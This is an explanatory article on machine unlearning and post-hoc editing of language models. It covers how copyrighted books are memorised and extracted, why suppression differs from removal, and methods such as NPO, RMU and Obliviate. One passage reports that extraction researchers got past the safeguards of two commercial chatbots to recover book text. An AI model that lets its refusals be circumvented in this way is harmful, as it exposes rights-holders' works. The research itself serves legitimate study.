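# Removing Copyrighted Text and Bias from Trained Language Models

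## What would it mean to remove a text or a bias from a trained model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train these models on enormous collections of books, web pages, news articles and song lyrics, many of them under copyright. People may object to a finished model because it can reproduce particular texts almost word for word, or because it has absorbed unfair associations from the collection as a whole, such as a tendency to call any nurse "she". *Post-hoc editing* means any change to a model's weights or internal activity after training that aims to remove or correct something the model learned. *Machine unlearning* is a more demanding form of editing, in which the edited model should behave as if its developer had never trained it on certain data.

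The idea of removing data from a trained model grew out of privacy law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates the interest to about 2016, when the European Union adopted a data protection regulation with a right to erasure. Researchers began to ask whether a company could honour one person's erasure request without discarding a model that had also learned from everyone else's data. With generative AI, the goals expanded to include copyright and safety. The same group counted 428 papers on unlearning on a single preprint server in 2024 up to early December, more than in all earlier years combined.

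### What training leaves in the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The US Copyright Office, in a passage that appears in HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* (2025), describes such a model in terms of "the probability of the next word given all the preceding words". The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a modern model. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Whatever a model has learned from a book is therefore in its weights. According to PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*, the Copyright Office also located the copyright problem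 in the weights rather than in the program code.

A database stores each record separately, so an administrator can delete one row without changing the others, but no part of a model corresponds to a row. During training, each passage shifts many weights slightly, and later passages shift the same weights again, until nobody can identify weights that store a given song and nothing else. Bogen and colleagues say there is no way to identify and delete a specific training example from a model's weights. It is comparatively easy to find a song in the training set and delete it before training starts, but that training produces a new model and leaves the old one unchanged.

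### Memorisation, extraction and the fifty-token rule

A model retains most of its training text only in a general way, as grammar, facts and turns of phrase, but it retains some passages word for word or nearly so. *Memorisation* is the storage of a particular training text in a model's weights, strong enough that someone can recover it. *Extraction* means getting the model to output that text exactly or almost exactly. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorisation a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. A successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, because the model has no other source for the words. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text wasn't memorised, since another prompt might have worked.

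Chance enters because a model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so that one prompt can lead to many continuations. Let x be the prompt and y₁ to yₙ the tokens that follow it in the book. The probability that the model produces exactly those tokens is a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

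The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 0.5%, and a 100-token passage about 0.003%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the model 50 tokens from a book and count the next 50 as extracted if their probability is at least 0.001. To meet that threshold, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of at least about 87% (the geometric mean). Fluent guessing falls far short of this threshold. When the group ran the same measurement with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025, after that model's training data ended, no passage reached even 10⁻¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

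The length of the passage matters as much as the probability. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. The study used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after it ended, which the model should not have memorised. The model was given 50 tokens of each passage, and its most probable continuation was compared with the original. For continuations of 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate. About 24% of the apparent extractions could therefore have come from prediction without memorisation. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

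Cooper describes fifty tokens, roughly 37 English words, as the field's accepted minimum length for a match. Lowering it can greatly change the reported result. Cooper criticizes a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that altered versions of commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper counted any run of five matching words, pooled matches from a hundred attempts per excerpt, and used prompts that already contained a summary of the passage. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, it reported that the output covered between 20% and 51% of the book, although no single attempt had matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt. It also omitted the obvious check of testing books too new for the models to have seen. Cooper accepts the paper's long unbroken matches, the longest of about 460 words, as real extraction, but objects to adding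 up fragments that individually prove nothing.

The threshold of 0.001 errs in the other direction, by missing memorised text. Cooper and colleagues paired books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors, and measured the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage of the later book's own prose. This ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ across the pairs. Anything above that level is evidence of memorisation, and by this test the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet with 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could reliably get only 12.3% of the novel word for word. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. More than half of the novel is therefore in the weights at probabilities too low for repeated sampling to produce it, so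 an editor who checks only the model's outputs would not find it.

### How much there is to remove

The book measurements support neither of the descriptions that court filings tend to give of a language model, as a giant copying machine or as a store of mere statistical correlations. In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half the sample at random and chose the other half by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book, they moved a window of 100 tokens forward ten characters at a time and computed the probability that a model would produce the second half of the window given the first. The results show which stretches of the book the model can continue verbatim.

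Most models had memorised very little of most books. No model had memorised more than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in one of the lawsuits. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* almost entirely, and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* passed the threshold. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, the model would produce the correct next 50 tokens at least half the time. The researchers also used the model to generate a near-complete copy of the 304-page book, giving it only a fragment of the first line. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the differences were mostly in spacing, capitals and italics.

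An average hides all this. Across random passages from Books3, the same model had memorised perhaps 0.6%. A defendant could fairly call that small, but it would be irrelevant to an author whose whole book was memorised. The measured amount also depends on the prompt. When prompted with 50 tokens of preceding text, Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800 tokens, it reproduced nearly 80%. Any measurement of how much text a model has memorised, or still retains after an edit, is therefore a lower bound.

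Llama 3.1 70B is a raw model without the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran their tests in August and September 2025 on four commercial models of that year, all of them since superseded. They counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words, well above the usual minimum. For the same Harry Potter volume, their best runs gave these results:

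| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. The researchers had to get past safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not for the other two. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books under copyright, mostly titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, and most runs recovered 10% or less. Still, even 4.0% of the Harry Potter book is about 3,200 words.

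### Removal and suppression

GPT-4.1's figure is low because the model returned a refusal at the end of the first chapter, which stopped the run. Ahmed and colleagues point out that this does not show that the later chapters are missing from the weights. Such a refusal is *suppression*, which stops a model from producing certain output whether or not the weights still hold it. *Removal* means ending the influence of certain training data on the weights. Bogen and colleagues built their analysis on this distinction and found that researchers and policymakers often treat the two as interchangeable.

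A company can suppress protected texts without changing the model's weights by putting a filter between the model and the user that compares each output with a list of those texts. The filter needs information about the texts to block them, so nothing has been removed from the system as a whole. Other suppression methods adjust the weights to make the unwanted output improbable. This looks more like removal, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside the model.

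Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on the birth cities of invented people. Kaleem then trained copies of them to stop giving the city for 48 of those people, while holding the lower layers of the network fixed so that the facts stayed encoded there by construction. For comparison, Kaleem trained other copies without any data on the 48 people. The two groups' answers to questions about the cities were practically indistinguishable. On a scale where 0.5 means that a test cannot tell the groups apart and 1 means that it always can, the answers scored between 0.52 and 0.55, while classifiers given the models' internal activity at the last layer scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The experiment used tiny models and one-word facts, which are very different from a novel in a commercial system, but it is enough to show that a fact has not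 necessarily been removed when a model stops giving it.

Removing data from the training set may also fail to stop a model from producing something like it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney World, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. A rights-holder concerned with a model's outputs may therefore need a different remedy from a regulator concerned with its training data.

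### A lyric and a stereotype

Bogen and colleagues also distinguish observed from latent information. *Observed information* is data shown to the model directly in training, such as a sentence containing somebody's phone number. *Latent information* follows from patterns across many items but appears in no single one. If one text places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan's house in Philadelphia, a model may be able to infer that Carlos is in Philadelphia on Thursday, though no document states it. Abstractions such as an artistic style or the notion of justice are even further removed from individual items. Deleting data acts directly on observed information but only indirectly on latent information, where nobody can guarantee its effect.

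A song lyric is observed information. Its publisher can name it, and the developer can search the training set for copies and put them into a *forget set*, the examples that an unlearning method tries to make the model lose. The *retain set* holds examples of what the model should keep. Afterwards, anyone can test for extraction by prompting with the first verse. Deciding what belongs in the forget set is harder than this suggests, because lyrics also appear in reviews, forum posts and parodies. Cooper and colleagues met the same problem when they tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, against Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. A few passages still scored as memorised. They were quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, that very likely appeared elsewhere in the training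 data. Deleting Coates's book from a training set would not remove those other copies. Even so, a developer can identify the text and check whether the model reproduces it.

The link between "nurse" and "she" is a *biased association*, which is a learned link between a social group and a trait, role or judgement that shifts a model's output unfairly. It is latent, meaning that no single document contains it. It comes from proportions across millions of sentences, most of them unobjectionable. A report that a certain nurse finished her shift, for example, may be true. Deleting any one of these sentences has no measurable effect. Deleting every sentence in which a nurse is a woman would remove a lot of accurate text, and the remaining text about hospitals, first names and caring work might well restore the link. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with the concept of Spider-Man,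 where a narrow deletion misses too much and a broad one removes comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. A stereotype is even harder to delimit because, unlike Spider-Man, it has no owner who can define it.

Success is also harder to define for bias than for text. Once a lyric is removed, the model should no longer be able to recite it. But after a correction for bias, "he" and "she" might be expected to be equally probable following "the nurse said that", or to match the actual make-up of the profession or of the country in question. People can reasonably disagree about which standard is right, and no measurement of the model will settle it.

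### The retrained reference model

For removing a text, there is a standard of success, at least in theory. The *retrained reference model* is the model that the same training procedure would produce if run from the start on the training set without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word "unlearning" should apply only to methods that aim to match this model. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. The definition therefore compares distributions of possible models rather than single models. Unlearning is exact if the edited models have the same distribution as the retrained ones, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a stated tolerance. That distance can be measured on the models' weights or on their outputs.

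By this standard, producing less of the unwanted output is not always better. A model that never saw a song may still complete an obvious rhyme, and an edited model that cannot do so has had too much removed. Kaleem found that the GPT-2 model never trained on the invented people gave their true birth cities a typical probability of about one in 8,000, as it might for any city, while the suppressed versions gave them one in a trillion or less. A score that rewards low probabilities would rank the suppressed models higher, although their avoidance of those particular cities is a trace of having learned them.

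The standard also applies to skills a model learned from the text, as well as to recitation. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on mathematical solutions without permission and later has to undo that training. The edited model may fail on every problem from the collection but still reason better for having trained on it. If a model retrained without the solutions also has the improved skill, the edited model may keep it. Otherwise, the skill counts as leftover influence and should be removed.

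Few people can make the comparison on a large commercial model because retraining one costs too much, and someone must still decide which copies, quotations and imitations belong in F. For a stereotype, there is no F to leave out, and a developer who retrains on rebalanced text must decide what the new proportions should be. Many researchers call any targeted suppression "unlearning", but Yoon and colleagues favor a stricter definition. Under that definition, an edit that weakens the link between "nurse" and "she" is post-hoc editing but not machine unlearning, and one can judge it only against a stated policy on how the model should write about nurses.

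## How do methods for erasing a text work?

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, October 2023) described the first well-known attempt to make a language model forget particular books. The attempt used about one GPU-hour of further training to try to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model that Meta had trained for more than 184,000 GPU-hours. Most later methods are simpler, but several reuse a part of this one.

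### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich identified two problems with erasing a text by reversing ordinary training, which means lowering the probability of each token that actually comes next. First, most words in a novel are predictable from ordinary English. If Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is" and the training penalises "Harry", the model mostly unlearns how introductions work. Second, the model may have learned more than one likely answer from the books. Llama 2 gave almost all its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione" as the first of Harry's two best friends, so lowering the probability of "Ron" would only make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

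They therefore looked for a replacement for every token, namely the word that a model without the books would have predicted at that point. No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions by going the other way. They trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the novels, which made it more inclined to finish any sentence with something from Harry Potter. If a token's score rises in this *reinforced* copy, it probably has to do with the books. (A score is the number a model gives each possible next token before it computes probabilities. To get the probabilities, it raises e to each score and divides by the total.) The generic scores are then

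generic = baseline − α × ReLU(reinforced − baseline)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so that only increases count, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the only candidates for the word after "a boy called Harry" are "Potter", "Smith" and "a", which the original model scores 5, 2 and 1. "Potter" then has a probability of about 0.94. The reinforced copy raises the score of "Potter" to 8 and leaves the other two unchanged. With α = 2, the generic score of "Potter" is 5 − 2 × (8 − 5) = −1. Its probability falls to about 0.04, and "Smith" becomes the most likely word at about 0.71. Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5.

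The subtraction fails where the original model already gives a name a probability close to 1, because extra training can barely raise it. It also fails where the reinforced copy shifts from "Ron" to "Hermione", since the formula then doesn't lower the score for "Ron". To address this, GPT-4 was used to build a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the novels, each with a neutral substitute, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. The original model processed the text with these substitutes, and its scores became the baseline in the formula. At each position, the token with the highest generic score became the new training target.

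Finally, they trained the original model for about 150 steps on the novels as written, plus some generated discussion of them, using the new answers as targets instead of the real next words. Hermione and Ron still appear in the model's prompt, but it learns to continue as if they came from an unfamiliar story. This is ordinary training on altered answers, which can change any weight in the model and does not locate the books in the weights.

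To test the result, the researchers wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored the completions for *familiarity*, counting explicit names or details from the books five times as heavily as general references to wizardry. Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The probability that the next word after "Harry Potter studies" would be "magic" fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter was, the edited model described a British actor, writer and director. Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

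Eldan and Russinovich reported some leaks themselves. The edited model still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and still completed a sentence about the wizards' insult with "Mudblood". They suspected that these leaks came from material about the books elsewhere in the training data. They also warned that novels full of invented names might be unusually easy to erase, and that textbooks and other non-fiction could be harder. They published the model and invited others to look for remaining leaks.

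Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tested the edited model on a 2019 iMac. In ten prompts, the model named Harry Potter twice and came close twice more, once with a villain called Voldemar Grunther. One answer defined "muggle" correctly but credited the series to Terry Pratchett. In a later trial, Shostack asked why a British man named Harry Potter might find his name a burden, and the model explained the problem by referring to J.K. Rowling's series. Ten prompts are too few to measure how much knowledge survived, but they refute the claim that the edit erased the model's ability to recall the books.

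Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the edited model more systematically in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They confirmed that familiarity was 77% lower than in the original model, and it stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. But they suspected that this measure overstated the method's success, because a completion scores well on familiarity by containing Harry Potter terms, and the training had taught the model to avoid those terms. So they asked trivia questions instead. The edited model did slightly better than the original on short answers, and nearly as well on questions with two options. Simple classifiers that read the edited model's internal activity could also identify the right answers to easy questions as accurately as they could in the original. The edit had suppressed a way of writing but left much of the knowledge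 in place.

Lynch and colleagues also found *collateral suppression*, the unintended loss of other text or abilities. The edited model's familiarity scores dropped for English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The original paper had tested general ability but not these related subjects.

Later work raised similar doubts about other methods. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, used automatically generated prompt endings to draw Harry Potter details out of models that had seemed successfully edited. Thaker et al. (2024), in *I'm Not Familiar with the Name Harry Potter*, found that simple prompting could produce results comparable to editing the weights. When Lynch and colleagues instructed the original model to feign ignorance, its familiarity with Harry Potter fell, but not to the edited model's level. Still, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged,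 a test that a prompted model can pass does not show that a text has been removed.

### Running the training backwards

Many methods nonetheless start from the idea that Eldan and Russinovich set aside, which is to reverse ordinary training. For a prompt x and a continuation y from the forget set, the usual training loss is −log P(y | x), which is small when the model assigns y a high probability. Ordinary training takes small steps that reduce this loss. *Gradient ascent* takes steps that increase it and, like ordinary training, adjusts any weight that affects the loss.

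Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, because the loss it increases, −log P, grows without bound as P approaches zero. It also acts weakly on a well-memorised word and close to full strength on one that the model has already stopped producing. In a simple classifier, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. For "Potter", 1 − p is 0.06 when p is 0.94, and rises to 0.96 once p has fallen to 0.04.

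Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They proved for a simple model that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. They also observed the collapse on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. When the team tried to make Llama 2 7B forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. The best stopping point varied from case to case, with no pattern they could discern.

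A common remedy is to add a *retain term*, so that each step also rewards the model for predicting the retain set:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

λ sets how much the retain set counts. The combination steers the weights towards changes that worsen performance on the forget set but not on the retain set, as far as such changes exist. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares gradient ascent with and without a retain term on TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget. The original model had a general usefulness score of 0.62. The score fell to zero with gradient ascent alone and to 0.56 with a retain term.

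That average is inflated by questions about real authors and world facts. On questions about the invented authors the model was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.42. The retain term preserved the model's general ability, but the model lost more than half of its recall of the material most similar to the erased text.

*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, changes the forget loss itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, which here is the text to forget. Let r be the probability that the edited model gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

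NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

and each of its steps equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is also 1. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. The pull therefore weakens as the model forgets the text. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the same simple setting as before, the weights drift under NPO only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a smaller β the pull weakens more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

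When the task was to forget 10% of the authors in TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept most of the model's usefulness and passed the benchmark's statistical comparison with a retrained model. With adjusted weightings, it also passed at 50% and 90%. Models trained with NPO gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, whereas gradient ascent tended to produce gibberish. A moderate retain term even improved forgetting, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while the facts changed.

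The fading delays the model's collapse but doesn't prevent it. In *UNDIAL*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and books. At first the model barely changed on the forget set. It then briefly began to unlearn before collapsing, though more slowly than under gradient ascent.

Fan and colleagues attributed NPO's problems to its comparison with the original model. At the first step r is 1 for every passage, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent and does some of its damage then. Later, because r has the original probability in its denominator, if two passages are now equally probable, the one that the model had memorised more strongly gets the smaller push. This is the wrong way round for copyrighted text, because an owner would complain about the strongly memorised passages.

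Their alternative, SimNPO, leaves the original model out and adjusts for the length of the text, n tokens:

SimNPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + P(y | x)^(β/n))

With β = 1, P(y | x)^(1/n) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. SimNPO's updates therefore weaken when the average token has become improbable, whatever its probability was at the start. On TOFU, when the task was to forget 5% of the authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forgetting, against 0.79 for NPO, and kept about the same general usefulness. However, its forget loss doesn't include the original model, so nothing in that loss keeps the edited model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models edited with SimNPO often drift away from the original and become much less useful, even with a retain term.

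### Training towards a fixed target

Dong and colleagues avoid the problem of when to stop by giving the training a destination. Their method, UNDIAL, takes the original model's scores at each position in the forget text and subtracts a fixed amount γ from the score of the token that really comes next:

target score of the true token = original score − γ

All other scores stay the same. The method converts the adjusted scores into probabilities and trains the model to reproduce them. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from a modified version of its own predictions. In the earlier example, γ = 3 lowers the score for "Potter" from 5 to 2, level with "Smith", and each then has a target probability of 0.42. UNDIAL computes these targets once from the original model, before the editing starts, so training stops pushing on the weights when the edited model matches them. Like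 the methods above, UNDIAL can adjust weights anywhere in the network, but its training has a definite endpoint.

Researchers tested UNDIAL, NPO and gradient ascent on GPT-Neo 125M, a very small model, using passages it was known to have memorised. One score, initially 0.202, measured how much of the passages the model still reproduced. Another, MAUVE, initially 0.718, measured how natural its other writing was. When each method had roughly halved the reproduction score, MAUVE was 0.685 for NPO, 0.674 for UNDIAL and 0.119 for gradient ascent. With stronger erasure, NPO cut reproduction to 0.038, but its MAUVE score fell to 0.026. UNDIAL cut reproduction to 0.019 and kept a MAUVE score of 0.450. Tripling UNDIAL's γ setting after that changed almost nothing.

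A score of 0.450 is still a considerable loss of quality. The objection about Ron and Hermione also applies to UNDIAL, because it lowers the probability of only the word that occurs in the text. If the next most likely word comes from the same book, the probability shifts to it. Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary was meant to prevent this, but compiling it requires another model.

### Internal activity and weight subtraction

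*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, doesn't touch the output probabilities directly. As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and the next layer works from that list. RMU interferes with the list. In the form that *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives, the loss has a part for forgetting and a part for retaining, each averaged over the texts in its set:

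RMU loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activity of the edited model at a chosen layer, and h₀ is that of the original. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far along u the target point lies. Training moves the activity for every forget text towards this same meaningless point and keeps the activity for retain texts where it was. Later layers then receive little useful information when the model reads a passage from the forget set.

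The developer chooses where to measure the activity and, separately, which layers may change, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) updated only layers 5, 6 and 7, for 50 or 100 steps. The weights in every other layer stay the same, so any information they hold about the forget set remains. Such an edit can stop the model from retrieving that information without changing most of the layers that might store it.

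RMU was designed to remove dangerous knowledge, and its best results are in that area. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B with a forget set compiled by experts, accuracy on a four-option biosecurity test fell from 71.0% to 27.8%, close to guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 59.7%. Later work on the method has mostly focused on the choice of c and u. *AdapRMU*, summarised in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), adjusts c to the strength of the activity it has to displace. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random direction u as unselective and concentrates the disturbance on features that matter for the forget set.

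A *task vector* is a record of what some extra training did to the weights. To erase a text with one, a developer trains a copy of the model on that text and subtracts the original weights θ₀ from the copy's weights θ₁. The difference is the task vector, and the developer then moves the original model in the opposite direction:

θ_edited = θ₀ − α × (θ₁ − θ₀)

This method resembles Eldan and Russinovich's, but it subtracts weights instead of scores. A single calculation moves each weight in the opposite direction from the extra training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the technique and used it to reduce toxic output and to make image classifiers lose the ability to do particular tasks. Dong and colleagues point out a danger in all methods that need a specially trained copy of the model. The copy contains the text to be erased in a more accessible form, so a leak of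 it would be worse than the original problem.

For memorised text, subtraction has done poorly. Fan and colleagues compared it with other methods on the book portion of MUSE. They scored each edited model from 0 to 100 on word-for-word recall of the books to be forgotten, and on its knowledge of the material to be kept:

| Method | Recall of the forget set | Knowledge of the retain set |
|---|---|---|
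| Original model | 99.6 | 67.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 48.3 |
| Task vector | 99.3 | 62.6 |

Subtraction had almost no effect on the books, and on the news portion it raised recall of the forget set from 58.3 to 77.4. In Dong and colleagues' tests on GPT-Neo, it did reduce reproduction, but doubling α from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the MAUVE score from 0.305 to 0.017. The usable range between no effect and a broken model seems narrow. Four other methods in the table stopped the model from reproducing any of the books, but even with the best of them, the model lost more than a quarter of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

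### Blocking only the exact words

Copyright complaints usually concern copied wording, and a model can answer questions about Dumbledore without reciting a chapter. Some methods therefore try to remove only the wording. In *SUV*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B and 500 famous books, most of them under copyright, with 3.46 million sentences in all. They took prompts from each book with a sliding window, had the model continue each one, and kept only the passages where the continuation closely matched the original. Since a model memorises only a small part of most books, this left far less text to edit.

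For each such passage, the model itself wrote an alternative continuation in a different genre. The researchers then used DPO, with the alternative as the preferred answer and the book's own words as the rejected one. DPO alone did a lot of harm, reducing the MMLU score from 65.4% to 54.9%. So they added two restraints on how the weights could move. *Gradient projection* compares each proposed change with the change that would best preserve performance on unrelated text. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part:

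g_new = g − [(g · k) / ‖k‖²] × k, whenever g · k < 0

where g is the change that would make the passage less likely and k the change that protects everything else. The other restraint estimates how much each weight matters to the memorised passages and to unrelated text. It then penalises large changes to weights that matter mostly to the latter.

In the version that favours copyright protection over general ability, the number of passages with an overlap score above 0.7 (1 is a perfect match) fell from 751 to 6, and the number above 0.5 fell from 1,264 to 23. The MMLU score fell by less than one point. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the edited model generated text that described the Dursleys as "perfectly normal, boring people" and mentioned money from the wizarding world, keeping the setting without reproducing the original sentence. A model edited by gradient ascent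 produced a row of commas from the same prompt.

The worst cases improved much less. The highest overlap score for any passage fell only from 1.00 to 0.86, and the length of the longest shared sequence fell from 99 to 85. A rights-holder with a claim about that passage would have gained little. The search for passages also finds only text that the model produces in a trial, and the measurements on *The Da Vinci Code* showed that much memorised text has too low a probability to turn up that way. SUV never trains on such passages, so there is no reason to expect it to remove them.

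*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) also targets exact wording. It changes the model's prediction at regular intervals in a memorised text, normally at every sixth token. At each of these positions, it takes the ten most probable tokens, deletes the correct one and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the running example, deleting "Potter" leaves "Smith" with 0.73 and "a" with 0.27. Training makes the model match this new distribution, while a second term in the loss keeps its predictions at all other positions as they were. One wrong token in six is enough to make the continuation diverge from the memorised text, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it.

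Russinovich and Salem first trained four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters to recite ten invented articles of about 380 words. Obliviate cut the longest match from over 360 words to 4 or 5. On excerpts from *Harry Potter*, *Moby-Dick* and other books that the models had already memorised, the longest match fell to between 2 and 5 words. They report that no benchmark fell by as much as 1%, but in their own figures Qwen 2.5 7B lost 2.1 points on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, after the edit for the invented articles and 1.8 points after the edit for the books. The other changes were small. Without the second term, the model's usefulness dropped sharply. Changing every token instead of every sixth also damaged the model, which began to repeat words.

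These tests used short prompts of 8 to 20 tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B reproduced much more of *Beloved* when its prompts were longer. Obliviate also deliberately leaves most of the memorised text in place. Given the book's preceding words, the edited model should still predict five out of six tokens about as well as before. Russinovich and Salem aim to prevent copying in normal use, and they accept that a determined person could recover the content, for example through a series of yes-or-no questions. Obliviate therefore suppresses the text, although it does so through the weights and needs no filter.

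### What to put in the forget set

All these methods depend on the examples that they receive. Zhu and colleagues asked whether the text to be forgotten is even the best choice. They had GPT-4o-mini write a synthetic textbook on the Harry Potter novels from nothing but the subject's name. The model listed ten subtopics and then wrote 20 points on each for four levels of reader, from primary school to doctoral student. It expanded each of these 800 points into five short chapters. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest. They then applied RMU to Llama 3 8B, once with this forget set and once with excerpts from the novels:

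| | Harry Potter quiz | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.6% | 75.3% | 63.8% |
| After RMU with excerpts | 36.8% | 20.6% | 50.0% |
| After RMU with the textbook | 26.2% | 73.3% | 61.1% |

The quiz had four options per question, so the model edited with the textbook was close to guessing. It also kept nearly all its other abilities, whereas editing with the excerpts wrecked its arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues credit the textbook's variety. A version generated without the intermediate steps was more repetitive and worked less well, with a quiz score of 36.5%. Eldan and Russinovich's remark about ordinary English suggests a further reason. A novel consists largely of sentences that could appear in any story, so scrambling the model's activity on them may also disrupt much of what it does with other text. The textbook may reduce this problem because almost every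 line mentions the novels' characters and events.

The advantage does not extend to biosecurity, where the synthetic textbook, with the same model and method, lowered test accuracy only to 49.2%, compared with 27.8% for the experts' collection. The Harry Potter quiz covers facts, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the model could still recite the novels. Their result therefore supports using textbooks as a forget set to remove knowledge of a book, but does not show whether they would also remove its wording. To suppress wording, SUV and Obliviate both train on the original sentences, so the developer needs a copy of the protected text.

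## How close do edited models come to models retrained without the text?

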